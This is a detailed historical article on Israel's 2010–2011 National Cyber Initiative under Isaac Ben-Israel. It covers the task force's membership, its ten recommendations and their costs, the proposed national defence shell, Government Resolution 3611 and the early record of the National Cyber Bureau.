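# Isaac Ben-Israel and Israel's National Cyber Initiative of 2010–2011

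## Israeli cyber defence before 2010 and the appointment of the task force

The National Cyber Initiative was a review of Israel's cyberspace policy. Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired major general and professor at Tel Aviv University, led it from November 2010 to May 2011 at Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's request. More than 80 people worked on it. On 7 August 2011 the government adopted many of its proposals in Resolution 3611 and created the National Cyber Bureau, a policy staff in the Prime Minister's Office. The Bureau began work in 2012 and grew into today's Israel National Cyber Directorate.

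The fullest record of the review is the task force's own Hebrew report, *המיזם הקיברנטי הלאומי* (2011), from Israel's Ministry of Science and Technology. The public copy is marked "not for distribution" and "version 03 for comment". Most other detailed accounts come from people close to the events. Lior Tabansky, whose articles supply much of what follows, was a researcher at the university workshop that helped write the report. The lawyer Deborah Housen-Couriel co-chaired one of the task force's subcommittees.

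### The arrangement of 2002

In 1997 the government launched Tehila, a service that protected the ministries' internet connections and hosted their websites, according to a National Cyber Bureau page held by the National Security Archive. Shmuel Even (2021) pointed out in *חקוק באבן*, a volume of his selected papers, that Tehila gave government offices secure browsing but, unlike comparable bodies in Western countries, did not link the agencies responsible for security in cyberspace.

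On 11 December 2002, the ministerial committee on national security adopted Resolution 84/B on responsibility for protecting the country's computerised systems. According to Tabansky's (2013) summary in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, the ministers distinguished information systems, which take in, store, process and pass on data, from control systems, which supervise and regulate measurable activities that machines carry out. A computer that runs a turbine is a control system, and an attacker who gains access to it can do physical damage.

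Under the resolution, a steering committee within the National Security Council, the prime minister's advisory staff on security, decided which bodies operated vital systems. The committee included senior officials and representatives of the security forces and the Bank of Israel. It acted on proposals from the National Information Security Authority (NISA), a unit of the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. NISA also assessed the threat, collected intelligence, set standards and supported defensive research, but its main power was to instruct the listed bodies. Tabansky (2020) explains in *Israel Defense Forces and National Cyber Defense* that each body had to employ staff to carry out NISA's instructions and pay for the work, including backup, recovery and any equipment NISA required. The Knesset amended a 1998 law on security in public bodies to give the instructions legal force.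 Privately owned bodies were not exempt, and executives who neglected the instructions faced sanctions.

Accounts differ on who chaired the steering committee. The task force wrote that the national security adviser headed it. Tabansky and Ben Israel (2015), in *The Israeli National Cybersecurity Policy Focuses on Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP)*, write that the Council's counter-terrorism adviser generally chaired it.

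Tabansky's *Cyberdefense Policy of Israel* (2013) gives a partly legal reason for assigning the job to a security service instead of the army, which had more technical staff. Putting soldiers in charge of computers in civilian companies would have raised legal and ethical objections, whereas Israeli law already allowed the Shin Bet and the police to intervene in civilian matters for security purposes. The Shin Bet also had an information security unit that looked after embassies and state-owned corporations, and the government built NISA on it. Tabansky and Ben Israel recount that the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange was reluctant to accept NISA's regulation.

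The list of regulated bodies began with just over a dozen organisations and grew. Those named in *National Cyber Security Organisation* (Housen-Couriel, 2017) include banks, hospitals, ports, the railways, the airline El Al, internet providers, and gas, energy and water companies. The army and the defence establishment protected their own systems.

That arrangement did not cover most of the country. The task force's diagram of the situation in 2011 showed five groups: defence infrastructure, critical infrastructure, other state infrastructure, commercial systems and private individuals. It marked the army as responsible for the defence systems and NISA for the critical ones, but listed nobody as responsible for the other three. Similarly, Tabansky writes that small and medium-sized businesses, non-governmental organisations and ordinary citizens had no state help with cyber security, because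 the police dealt only with what the law defined as cybercrime. A series of small incidents in small firms could also add up to serious harm without affecting any vital body, and nobody was responsible for the computers embedded in cars and navigation devices.

### Ben-Israel and the decision of 2002

Ben-Israel spent most of his military career in the air force, in operations, intelligence and weapons development, and earned a doctorate in philosophy while serving. He headed MAFAT, the defence ministry's administration for weapons research and development, from January 1998 until he retired from the army in 2002. He sat in the Knesset from June 2007 to February 2009. According to his biography on the website of Cyber Week, the conference he chairs, he served there on the foreign affairs and security, finance, and science committees and chaired a subcommittee on homeland security. In 2010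 he became chairman of the National Council for Research and Development (NCRD), which advises the government on civilian research.

His academic base was the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security at Tel Aviv University, which he headed, according to a 2012 conference booklet from the university. He also co-headed the cyber warfare programme at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank, according to a 2017 INSS memorandum. He therefore knew the subject as a buyer of military technology, a legislator and an academic before Netanyahu approached him.

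He also claims a part in the arrangement he later reviewed. He told Israel Hayom, in *Israeli cybersecurity a cut above*, that protecting critical infrastructure "was my initiative starting in the year 2000". In The Jerusalem Post's *How Israel became a leader in cyber tech and investment*, he described a letter he drafted as head of MAFAT while Ehud Barak was prime minister (July 1999 to March 2001). He argued, roughly, that Israel had an advantage in cyberspace as long as few others understood what was possible there. Once everyone understood, the advantage would become a weakness, because Israel was more developed than its enemies and ran everything by computer.

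Tabansky's work supports part of this. He writes that MAFAT started the staff work at the National Security Council that led to Resolution 84/B, because years of defence work had shown how vulnerable civilian infrastructure was. But he credits the directorate without naming its head, and he is Ben-Israel's colleague and co-author. It seems safe to say that the warning came from the organisation Ben-Israel ran. It is plausible that Ben-Israel personally started the process, but that claim rests on his own word.

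### How the commission arose

Tabansky writes that, after several attempts to start a change, Netanyahu asked the National Security Council to review cyber security policy, but "it looks as though" the Council did not do so. The steering committee was part of the Council, so the Council would have been reviewing an arrangement it oversaw. Netanyahu then approached Ben-Israel, who accepted in August 2010. That same month, the press reported that Ben-Israel would be appointed to the NCRD.

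Eviatar Matania, who became the first head of the National Cyber Bureau, starts the story earlier, with Netanyahu's visit in 2010 to Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. He calls the visit the tipping point in ISRAEL21c's *How Israel became the world's cyber powerhouse*, an article about a book he wrote years afterwards. Matania says Netanyahu "was astonished by what he heard from the soldiers", which was that attackers could strike Israel from anywhere in the world, but that a small country with strengths in technology and security could also take a lead. In 2010 Matania was at MAFAT, responsible for Talpiot, a military programme that trains scientists, and he joined one of the subcommittees. He was recalling the visit years later and does not claim in the article to have been there. His account is compatible with Tabansky's, since an alarmed prime minister might well have asked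 his security staff for a review and then looked elsewhere when none arrived.

Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, also became public in 2010. Tabansky wrote in 2020 that its discovery pushed cyber security to the top of policy agendas worldwide, and he described Netanyahu's approach to Ben-Israel in the next sentence. The order of events is consistent with a causal link, but he offers no evidence for one, and his 2013 account does not mention Stuxnet. The task force justified its work in the background section of its report by citing the growing dependence of states, companies and citizens on computers, without naming Stuxnet.

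Foreign examples had a clearer influence once the work had begun. One subcommittee surveyed research programmes, standards and laws in selected countries and in bodies such as NATO and the European Union, looking for models to imitate. It read the White House's *Cyberspace Policy Review* of 2009, among other sources, and observed that heads of government often led cyber policymaking themselves. This does not show that Netanyahu ordered the review because another country had held one.

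Ben-Israel gives the date of the formal appointment as 17 November 2010 in his covering letter to the prime minister. (His Cyber Week biography has 2011, which must be wrong.) Some preparation seems to have come earlier. The annexes include a letter on academic needs, dated 22 October 2010, from a researcher at Ben-Gurion University. A glossary in the report also cites a document by "Levi and others" with the initiative's title and the year 2009, though that may be a slip.

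Netanyahu's exact instructions are not public, and the page headed "prime minister's guidelines" is blank in the published copy of the report. The task force stated its aim as placing Israel among the five leading countries in cyberspace by 2015. In the covering letter, Ben-Israel used the Hebrew term for a basketball team's starting five. He and Matania later attributed the ambition to Netanyahu. The executive summary contains no criteria for such a ranking, and Ben-Israel acknowledged to The Jerusalem Post in 2021 that cyber power is hard to measure, since one could count jobs, patents, publications or demonstrated capabilities.

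The goal was wider than defence. The task force took cyberspace to include computers, automated systems and networks, the software and data in them, the traffic between them, and the people who use them all. It set itself three questions:

- What steps would develop the field in Israel and secure the country's position in the world?
- What knowledge infrastructure did Israel need for supercomputing?
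- What changes in organisation, responsibility, policy and regulation would let it cope with threats?

Only the last of these was a direct sequel to Resolution 84/B.

### The members and their tasks

Ben-Israel built the task force around an existing body, the High Committee for Science and Technology, which he chaired as head of the NCRD. Its members controlled or advised on most of the public money for research. Manuel Trajtenberg headed the committee that plans and budgets higher education, Ophir Shoham headed MAFAT, and Avi Hasson was chief scientist at the industry ministry, whose office funds company research. Eugene Kandel led the National Economic Council in the Prime Minister's Office. The director general of the finance ministry, the head of its budget division, and Ruth Arnon, president of the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities, also took part.

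A second group of members, from the security side, joined the committee for the initiative. They included Nadav Zafrir, the commander of Unit 8200; Erez Kreiner, the head of NISA; Ayala Hakim, who commanded the army's unit for communications and information technology; Nitzan Nuriel, the head of the Counter-Terrorism Bureau in the National Security Council; and the chief scientist of the Atomic Energy Commission. Eight subcommittees did the detailed work over about half a year.

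| Subcommittee | Task | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, monitoring and control | Examine present and future needs in cyber defence, including those of the economy and society | Danny Dolev, Hebrew University |
| Encryption and simulation | Examine needs in encryption and in simulated networks for research, testing and training | Mina Teicher, Bar-Ilan University |
| Supercomputing and broadband | Examine needs and recommend a plan | Jacob Nagel, MAFAT |
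| Action | Examine how to develop the ability to act in cyberspace, and fit it into Israel's overall approach | Not published |
| Economic benefits | Judge what the proposals would be worth to the economy and to industry | Eugene Kandel, National Economic Council |
| Academic benefits | Identify gaps in research and what universities could add to national capabilities | Ehud Gazit, Tel Aviv University |
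| Policy and legislation | Compare Israel's research policy, cooperation, standards and laws with those abroad | Deborah Housen-Couriel, Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, and Nitzan Nuriel |
| Protection of vital computer systems | Review existing protection and recommend an overall defence policy | Nitzan Nuriel, Counter-Terrorism Bureau |

The public report has chapters for seven of these subcommittees. It has no chapter or member list for the "action" subcommittee, and Ben-Israel's letter mentions a separate classified part. Tabansky writes that one subcommittee was classified, and this was almost certainly the "action" subcommittee. That may also be why he had counted only seven in 2013.

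Shaldor, an Israeli business consultancy, added an analysis of organisation and budgets. One of its vice-presidents sat on the economic subcommittee, and two of its consultants helped to draft that subcommittee's chapter. The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop had a larger role. The title page credits it with helping to write the report, and Ram Levi, a research fellow there, edited the report, served as the initiative's secretary, and sat on the High Committee and at least three subcommittees. Housen-Couriel was also a fellow of the Workshop. Ben-Israel therefore had his own academic staff at the centre of a government review. This probably helped to finish the review in six months, and it gave a small group great influence over how the findings of 80 people reached the prime minister.

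The mixed membership had practical uses. A proposal for a university research centre came before the man who set university budgets, and the treasury could object to costs before the report reached the cabinet. Researchers such as the cryptographer Adi Shamir worked with army officers, and Dorit Dor of the security company Check Point sat with a NISA official who kept the defence panel's records. NISA and Unit 8200 had a say in the plan, so neither could easily dismiss it later as the work of outsiders.

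Although MAFAT's head sat on the High Committee, the policy subcommittee reported that it had no detailed information on MAFAT's specific projects. It also failed to get even a preliminary picture of Israel's security cooperation with foreign bodies.

Some of those involved were also judging their own work. Nuriel's bureau ran the steering committee under Resolution 84/B, and Nuriel chaired the panel that reviewed the resolution, with Kreiner of NISA among its members. The panel was frank about the steering committee's difficulties but concluded that the division of responsibility between the operating agencies needed no change. University researchers likewise helped define the academic needs that the state would be asked to fund.

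The published lists of members include nobody from the justice ministry, the communications ministry, the Bank of Israel or civil society. The Bank had a seat on the 2002 steering committee, and the task force counted the Bank's supervisor of banks among the country's assets in information security. The communications ministry licensed the companies that carried most Israeli internet traffic, and the policy subcommittee thought the ministry's powers over them deserved more study. The justice ministry's authority for law, technology and information was responsible for protecting personal data online. No listed member came from that authority or any other office responsible for privacy, although the task force was about to propose a national system for detecting attacks on computer networks.

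## What the task force found and recommended in May 2011

Ben-Israel sent the task force's conclusions to Netanyahu with a letter dated 5 May 2011, although the Hebrew date on it corresponds to 11 May. He suggested that the president, the cabinet, the army's senior command and the heads of the Shin Bet and the Mossad read the full version, including the classified part. The public draft of the report is unfinished, and several central chapters, including those on general strategy and national benefits, contain only a heading. The findings and proposals therefore come from an executive summary and the subcommittees' chapters, which sometimes conflict.

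At a conference of the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, Ben-Israel said only that the unpublished work on "action" dealt with things that could not be discussed, according to Hayadan, an Israeli science news site. The economic subcommittee, however, valued the world market for "action products", almost certainly tools for attacking computers, at $1–1.5 billion and described demand as small but growing fast. It also suggested looser export rules for products that would not endanger Israel or that buyers could get elsewhere.

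### What the subcommittees found

The subcommittee on vital systems found that the 2002 steering committee struggled to take an overall national view, and that no other body set cyber policy for the country. The defence subcommittee listed the resulting weaknesses. Israel had no national direction in cyber defence, no body with powers over the civilian sector, and no ability to respond to the threat in routine times or emergencies. Israel also did too little research on defence, and people underestimated the danger.

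The task force also questioned the idea of a list of critical bodies. Such a list works if officials can judge each body separately, but the defence subcommittee warned that a very wide attack on commercial systems could amount to an attack on the whole state. Ben-Israel told the conference that disrupting three or four less critical systems would be critical. Levi, in *The Fifth Fighting Space*, called such systems "sub-critical" and gave hospitals, clinics, local councils and gas plants as examples. He concluded that Israel should re-examine a model that protected vital networks regardless of their connections to other systems.

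The reasoning is plausible, but neither man worked through a case. Ben-Israel's example was an attacker who distorts the exchange rate by breaking into the banks' computers, which is an attack on one function rather than a combined failure of several. A reader who claimed to know the procedure objected in the comments on Hayadan that an absurd figure would not get through, because the Bank of Israel samples prices at random over two hours and an economist checks the result before publication.

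The task force found that Israeli cryptography was strong in theory and weak in application. Israeli universities had about 20 researchers in the field, mostly theorists, and about 15 in security engineering. The executive summary describes research in industry as very sparse, while the encryption chapter describes a developed industry of dozens of companies, with about 2% of the world's patents in the field. Both can be true if the companies mainly built products on known methods. The encryption subcommittee was more worried that ministries and operators of critical infrastructure protected themselves with commercial products that the manufacturers also sold to Israel's adversaries.

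The subcommittee estimated that the defence establishment needed 40 more senior researchers in encryption and related fields. Universities promote people for what they publish, so classified work could damage a career. The subcommittee suggested summer workshops and sabbaticals inside the defence establishment, and compensation for researchers whom the state barred from publishing. Only very senior security officials would keep a veto.

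### The ten recommendations

The executive summary has ten numbered recommendations. The consultancy Shaldor estimated most of the costs, which the economic subcommittee collected in a summary table.

| No. | Proposal | Cost over five years (NIS million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a) A national cyber headquarters; (b) an executive body for the civilian sector | 50–100 |
| 2 | Policy and legislation to help the cyber industry, including clearer export licensing | 50–100 |
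| 3 | (a) Research centres and grants; (b) a national supercomputing centre | 350–450 |
| 4 | (a) A simulator of computer networks; (b) a laboratory to certify security products | 150–200 |
| 5 | Education and public awareness, from kindergarten to university | 300–350 |
| 6 | Tools to keep vital systems running during an attack and restore them afterwards | 100–150 |
| 7 | A national cyber defence shell | 200–300 |
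| 8 | Security tools for individual organisations and citizens | 275–325 |
| 9 | Israeli-made security products | 550–750 |
| 10 | A committee to follow up the plan | About 1, counted under 3 |

The ranges add up to about NIS 2–2.7 billion, or roughly $600–800 million at the time. They exclude some large items, such as spare communication lines for emergencies, which could have cost hundreds of millions to billions of shekels.

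Levi counted twelve recommendations. The public draft has ten numbered recommendations, or thirteen if the lettered parts count separately, so he may have worked from a different version.

The certification laboratory (4b), one of the smaller proposals, would test encryption and security products, and regulators would require critical infrastructure and government systems to use the approved ones. But the laboratory might reject a product because of a classified weakness. It could not then explain the decision to the manufacturer, who might petition the High Court.

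Recommendation 9 was the most expensive and had the weakest economic support. The defence subcommittee wanted Israeli antivirus software, a secure compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) and commercial clouds in Israel. It feared that adversaries could plant hostile code in foreign products, and that Israelis would lose access to foreign clouds if an attack cut Israel's internet connection. The economic subcommittee accepted that such products could prevent serious damage, but doubted that companies could sell them abroad or even in Israel. It proposed moving recommendations 8 and 9 to the defence budget. Its table still shows private investors paying NIS 450 million towards recommendation 9, though it is hard to see why they would.

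Recommendation 10 assigned the follow-up to the High Committee for Science and Technology, which would report to the prime minister, so the people who wrote the plan would also have judged its progress.

### A headquarters and a body for civilians

The headquarters proposed in recommendation 1a would replace the steering committee and write policy for protecting computer systems. It would promote education and the development of security tools, design regulation, and prepare an emergency plan. The subcommittee on vital systems also wanted a national situation room and a response team.

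Recommendation 1a does not specify where in government the headquarters would be. The economic subcommittee wanted a senior minister to lead the effort, although its list of projects also allowed for a senior adviser to the prime minister. It argued that a policy body should run the headquarters, rather than one of the agencies that did the protecting. Shaldor's estimate assumed only three dedicated posts, at NIS 3 million a year.

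In recommendation 1b, which is one sentence long, the task force proposed that the government create an executive body for the security of the civilian sector or extend the powers of an existing one, such as NISA. Shaldor assumed the body would need 40 employees and about NIS 13 million a year. Levi mentioned only the second option, an enlarged NISA that would deal with both national infrastructure and civilians.

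The advice to leave the existing agencies' responsibilities unchanged concerned vital infrastructure, while 1b concerned organisations that no agency was responsible for, so the two do not strictly contradict each other.

The two proposals are harder to combine in practice. If NISA took on the civilian sector, a unit of the Shin Bet would oversee ordinary businesses, a large change even if its duties towards the listed bodies stayed the same. A new agency would avoid that, but the two agencies would have to handle some attacks together, since a clinic under the new agency might depend on an electricity company under NISA. The task force's argument about linked failures suggests that such cases would matter most. Recommendation 1a would put the headquarters above both agencies, but the powers it lists do not include giving them orders.

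### The national cyber defence shell

The defence shell, the most ambitious technical proposal, was meant to cover the space between the well-protected security organisations and the country's borders, where most public, commercial and private computers were. It would protect "customers" chosen in advance, and its designers hoped to detect an attack while the attacker was still preparing it.

An attack on one of these customers would pass through the system as follows:

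1. Sensors at the entrances to Israel's networks and at key points inside them collect data. Some connect to the security software that organisations already use to gather records from their own computers.
2. An analysis centre searches the data in real time, using data mining and machine learning, and produces alerts.
3. Staff at a control centre make a first check of each alert and pass serious ones to senior decision-makers. Investigators identify the attack and look for a remedy, while a service desk keeps the customers informed.
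4. A response team blocks the attacking addresses, distributes defensive tools and sends people to important sites. It also contacts the countries or internet providers from which the attack comes, and handles forensic and legal work.

A legal and supervisory unit would check that the whole system complied with the law and privacy rules, and would propose new legislation where necessary. The control centre would also keep an archive of traffic, so that investigators could search it for signs of a newly discovered attack. A simulator would replay archived data to test new detection methods, and another system would remove identifying details so that universities and companies could use the data for research. The designers planned to begin with commercial software and add purpose-built systems later.

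The cost was uncertain. The defence chapter of the task force's report gives Shaldor's estimate as tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for development alone. The economics chapter gives a five-year cost of NIS 400–500 million in its text but NIS 200–300 million in its summary table. The difference probably comes from an entry of NIS 125 million for development. Shaldor also allowed NIS 15 million for a physical centre and, after three years of development, NIS 55 million a year for maintenance and salaries. The five-year total is therefore NIS 250 million if the NIS 125 million is a single payment, or NIS 500 million if it recurs in each of the three years.

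The economic subcommittee expected private investors to pay about half of the lower figure, because Israeli companies could sell similar systems abroad. It estimated Israel's share of that market at hundreds of millions of dollars. The defence subcommittee also listed foreign sales among the benefits but marked them "doubtful".

The defence subcommittee acknowledged a built-in conflict with privacy, since some of its projects had to process information about users. It proposed that every project include an independent analysis of the possible harm to privacy, and that the state fund research on methods such as data mining that hides personal details. It called this a partial, initial solution. Its description of the shell did not specify whether the sensors would read the content of messages or only data about the traffic. The archive would keep material for "a long period", but the description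 set no limit. The supervisory unit was one of the shell's components, so it would not have been an outside check.

The executive summary places the control centre in the national headquarters, which also conflicts with recommendation 1a. A small policy staff would then have run a national monitoring system, although the economic subcommittee had argued for keeping policy separate from execution.

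### Research centres and the supercomputer

In Recommendation 3a, the task force called for an academic research centre, more grants and students, and incentives for Israeli scientists abroad to return. It also asked the army and military intelligence to change their policy on publishing academic work. The defence subcommittee wanted a larger programme, with four research institutes, ten doctoral projects a year, and eight to ten courses at each university.

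In recommendation 3b, the task force proposed a national supercomputing centre with a 200-teraflop machine, capable of 200 trillion calculations a second. The subcommittee under Jacob Nagel of MAFAT had found "islands" of expertise in universities, companies and the defence establishment, which rarely worked together. Most of the companies it surveyed had clusters of up to about 1,000 processor cores and no serious shortage of equipment, but they lacked people who knew how to use advanced machines well. Some potential users did not know what a supercomputer could do for them, so they did not report a need.

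The centre would do research, train specialists, carry out development projects and advise users. Selling computer time would not be its main purpose. It would grow to 20 researchers and five support staff, and representatives of industry and the defence establishment would help manage it. The subcommittee estimated that the centre would need NIS 34 million in the first year, an average of NIS 33 million in each of the next three, and NIS 44 million a year after that.

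The subcommittee insisted on steady funding, and preferred no decision at all to a single large purchase, because a supercomputer becomes uneconomic within three or four years. Israeli universities had already bought machines through a shared computing centre, and these became obsolete when the investment stopped.

The case for the national centre includes a claim that the United States invested more than $100 billion a year in supercomputing, which is hard to believe when the economic subcommittee valued the market for such products at about $9 billion. A more serious weakness is the budget. Nagel's subcommittee wrote that equipment always mattered less than knowledge, yet equipment accounts for about NIS 110 million of the NIS 135 million planned for the first four years. The subcommittee justified this by arguing that a national centre without a powerful computer would have little influence.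 That may be right, but it also accepted that an outside supplier could run the machine, so the centre did not have to own one.

The universities' needs were somewhat different. The academic subcommittee held a round-table discussion and gathered letters and emails from researchers, most of them written in February and March 2011. The correspondents included Oded Hod of Tel Aviv University, Professor Bar Yosef of the Technion and representatives of the Weizmann Institute. The subcommittee concluded that universities needed better local computers, faster connections and expert advice, but not necessarily a central computing service, and it supported a centre for knowledge and research.

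The task force called the supercomputing centre necessary for security needs but not sufficient. It planned a separate simulator under recommendation 4a, with NIS 70 million over five years for basic capabilities. Hayadan added some confusion when it reported that Israel would use the supercomputer to simulate attacks and to fight hackers in an emergency. A commenter who claimed to work in the field replied that most information security work consists of finding weaknesses, for which a supercomputer is little help. That objection is fair, but it applies more to the news report than to the proposal.

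### The case for state money

The economic subcommittee, under Eugene Kandel, found that Israeli cyber companies were already among the world's leaders, that private capital was not in short supply, and that the sector would probably grow without special help. Private investment had totaled billions of shekels in recent years.

Its argument for intervention began with defence. Protecting the country is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay, so the market will not supply enough of it. The state would have to develop new defensive abilities anyway, so helping companies turn them into products would cost little extra, and a stronger industry would make defence cheaper. Knowledge also spreads between companies, so the economy gains more from research than the company that pays for it does. Kandel's subcommittee thought the real question was how the government should intervene,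 since it was already a regulator, a customer and a funder of research.

It therefore proposed that the defence establishment move more of its cyber development into industry, as the air force had done with weapons. It also proposed using regulation to create a first market for new products, and rating each company's protection, which could help insurers price risk. A dedicated administration would coordinate the support.

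The subcommittee also acknowledged that new projects would mostly take people from other companies, because unemployment among information technology workers was close to zero. Their old employers would produce less, wages might rise, and other technology firms could become less competitive. Counting the new jobs would therefore greatly overstate the real gain. No one had compared the projects with research in other fields, where the same money might have achieved more.

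For these reasons the subcommittee advised ministers to choose projects by their value for defence and to treat economic gains as a supplement. It assigned recommendations 8 and 9 to the defence budget but otherwise declined to rank the proposals Netanyahu received, which were worth more than NIS 2 billion.

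## From the report to the National Cyber Bureau, 2011–2014

Netanyahu announced the plan at a press conference on 18 May 2011, within two weeks of Ben-Israel's letter. According to Globes' *Gov't sets up national cybernetic taskforce*, he ordered a special budget for a five-year programme that included basic research, a supercomputer centre at a university, academic centres of excellence and help for Israeli scientists to return from abroad. He also promised to remove obstacles to cyber exports. His office cited a 2008 attack that shut down the Bank of Israel's website and June 2010 attacks on sites including the Tel Aviv municipality's. Globes reported that the government had set up the new body that day, but ministers did not vote on it until August.

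Reports put the funding at "hundreds of millions of shekels" but differed on what it would pay for. *Israel prepares for cyber attack* (law.co.il, 2011) describes it as money to set up and run the new body, while Ben-Israel spoke to Globes of investment in cyber defence generally. The task force's proposals had totalled NIS 2–2.7 billion, so even allowing for private money, the government seems to have planned on a smaller scale.

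On 5 July, Globes reported that Ben-Israel had presented the recommendations to the Knesset's science and technology committee. He said the headquarters should report directly to the prime minister, a point the executive summary had left open. The headquarters' budget would be NIS 100 million, according to Globes' *Israel vulnerable to cyber attack on civilian targets* (2011).

### What the ministers adopted

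The government passed Resolution 3611 on 7 August. It is available in an unofficial English translation, *Advancing National Cyberspace Capabilities* (Government of Israel, 2011). It created the National Cyber Bureau in the Prime Minister's Office and turned most of the other recommendations into headings for a work plan. The head of the Bureau had to submit that plan within 90 days of taking office. The resolution named Ben-Israel and required the plan to be based on his "working principles".

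| Recommendation | Treatment in Resolution 3611 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. National headquarters | A Bureau under the prime minister | Adopted, but the steering committee stayed for the time being |
| 1b. Executive body for civilians | None; the Bureau would propose a new division of responsibility | Deferred |
| 2. Help for the cyber industry | Better export procedures and "proper oversight"; work on laws and regulation | Adopted in general terms |
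| 3a. Academic research centre and grants | A request that the higher education authorities examine a centre | Softened |
| 3b. Supercomputing centre | Promotion of a "center of knowledge", with a similar request if it was academic | Softened |
| 4. Simulator and certification laboratory | Development of simulation and national accreditation | In the work plan |
| 5. Education and awareness | Among the Bureau's general tasks | Adopted in general terms |
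| 6. Emergency tools | Development of such tools | In the work plan |
| 7. Defence shell | Development of a shell | In the work plan |
| 8. Tools for organisations and citizens | Solutions for "local cyber defense" | In the work plan |
| 9. Israeli-made products | Domestic solutions and technologies | In the work plan |
| 10. Follow-up by the High Committee | None; the Bureau would follow up government decisions | Dropped |

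In August, ministers approved one new institution and a list of things for it to work on, so Levi's summary that the government approved the recommendations overstates the decision.

The proposals for research centres lost the most detail. The Bureau had to ask the Council for Higher Education and its planning and budgeting committee to "examine the possibility" of a cyber research centre. This wording may only reflect the budgeting committee's control over university money, and the committee's head, Manuel Trajtenberg, already knew the plan. But the supercomputing proposal also lost its 200-teraflop machine and the steady funding for at least ten years that Jacob Nagel's subcommittee had insisted on.

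The resolution contains one line on the defence shell, with no mention of the legal and supervisory unit that the task force had included in its design. It does not address privacy. *Towards a Cybersecurity Policy Model* (Benoliel, 2014), a law review article that used the Bureau as a case study, listed the balance between security and civil liberties among the considerations for a national cyber policy.

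Ministers limited the cost of establishing and running the Bureau in 2011 to NIS 4.5 million, which covered less than five months. Globes reported a recommendation of NIS 100 million, but that was probably the top of the task force's five-year range for the headquarters and the civilian body together. The resolution also provided three posts to start with, as many as Shaldor had assumed for the headquarters. The rest of the plan had no budget yet, and Netanyahu was to agree on one with the finance minister and bring it to the government within two months.

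### An adviser with few powers

The Bureau was an advisory body that recommended policy to the prime minister and the government, prepared their discussions and followed up on their decisions. It had to give its advice on foreign affairs and security through the National Security Council, which, in Tabansky's account, had apparently failed to carry out the review Netanyahu first asked for.

The resolution did not apply to the "special bodies", which were the army, the police, the Shin Bet, the Mossad and the defence establishment. The defence establishment included companies that developed or made security equipment for defence bodies, so part of private industry was also exempt. The Bureau and the special bodies had 120 days to agree on separate arrangements. The Bureau was also supposed to assemble a national intelligence picture of cyber threats, but most of the information would have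 to come from agencies it could not instruct.

Its strongest formal power was to decide which body was responsible for a given subject. It could use this power only when clearly nobody was responsible, or when several bodies worked in the same area without coordination. Suppose that nobody was responsible for the computers of private clinics, and the Bureau wanted to give the job to the health ministry. The procedure would run as follows:

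1. The Bureau publishes a decision that defines the ministry's responsibility and its relations with other bodies. The decision takes effect within 30 days, unless the Bureau sets a later date.
2. The head of any relevant body may object in writing to the prime minister, the minister in charge and the Bureau. An objection suspends the disputed part, and the rest of the decision stands.
3. If the objection concerns the objector's own area of responsibility, the dispute goes to the prime minister, who either rules on it or refers it to the government or the ministerial committee on national security for discussion within 120 days.

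The ministry could therefore block the decision for months by sending a letter. The resolution set no deadline for a final ruling after the prime minister referred a dispute onward, so the suspension could last longer than 120 days. The Bureau could settle a question quickly only if everyone accepted its answer or the prime minister was willing to take its side.

The Bureau could not create a new body either. The obvious existing candidate in the civilian sector was NISA, but it was exempt because it was part of the Shin Bet. Any change in its civilian role also had to follow a recommendation from the head of the Shin Bet. The Bureau's power to fill gaps was therefore poorly suited to the largest gap the task force had found.

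### The start of the Bureau and the missed deadline

While the deputy director general of the Prime Minister's Office was responsible for setting up the Bureau, the NCRD under Ben-Israel continued to promote his recommendations. His Cyber Week biography credits him with founding the Bureau, probably in reference to this interim role.

On 26 July, before the cabinet vote, a civil service committee recommended that the government appoint the Bureau's first head without a public tender. The position carried the salary of a ministry's director general and a three-year term that the prime minister could extend by three more years. The post went to Eviatar Matania, who had been a research associate at the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop. The Bureau began work when he took office in January 2012.

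Matania also replaced the national security adviser on the 2002 steering committee, which supports the task force's account of who formally headed it. The task force had wanted the headquarters to replace the committee, but ministers kept it until Matania proposed a general defence concept to replace Resolution 84/B. He had to do this within 120 days of the Bureau's start, or by about the beginning of May 2012. The proposal would also cover the committee's future and NISA's civilian duties.

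He missed that deadline by a wide margin. The government settled the question only in February 2015, when it passed *Advancing the National Preparedness for Cyber Security* (2015) under the 2011 clause that had required the proposal. The State Comptroller, who audits the government, examined the Bureau between September 2013 and July 2015 and found in the annual report *דוח שנתי 67א* that the delay had held up legal changes and most of the reorganisation needed to protect more of the civilian sector.

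The Bureau had also not finished mapping Israeli cyberspace and had no timetable for doing so, so it could not determine which civilian organisations needed protection. In August 2012 it had recommended that ministries use their existing regulatory powers to improve cyber security in their own sectors, but some regulators were still inactive when the audit ended. The Bureau and the Shin Bet helped sector regulators separately, and the Comptroller found no sign that the Bureau had coordinated this work with the Shin Bet. The 2002 decision required the steering committee's heads to report to ministers on the state of critical systems, but they had not done so by December 2014. Matania had been responsible for the committee for almost three years of that period.

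The Comptroller credited the Bureau with broadening and deepening the government's work on cyber security, but criticized the state's preparations for growing more slowly than the threat to civilians, except in a few areas such as critical infrastructure.

### Money for companies, universities and schools

The Bureau moved faster where it could pay other organisations to act. Its own web page, probably from early 2013, lists four programmes with budgets.

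| Programme | Partner | Planned sum (NIS million) | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidma, for research and development in cyber companies | Chief scientist of the industry ministry | 80 | Two years from 2013 |
| Academic research fund | Science ministry | 32 | 2012–2014 |
| Scholarships for advanced degrees | Science ministry | 16 | 2012–2014 |
| Masad, for technology with both civilian and defence uses | MAFAT | 10 | 2012–2013 |

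These figures are the Israel National Cyber Bureau's planned spending and total NIS 138 million. That is 5% to 7% of what the task force's proposals would have cost, although the periods differ and the page does not list everything the Bureau did. The chief scientist and the head of MAFAT had sat on the High Committee, and the NCRD belonged to the science ministry, so the money went through offices that had helped write the plan.

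Companies received the largest share, NIS 90 million of the total. Eugene Kandel's economic subcommittee had advised ministers to choose such projects by their value for defence. The Bureau's page gives the Kidma programme's purpose and budget but doesn't list the projects it funded, so it doesn't show whether Kidma followed that advice.

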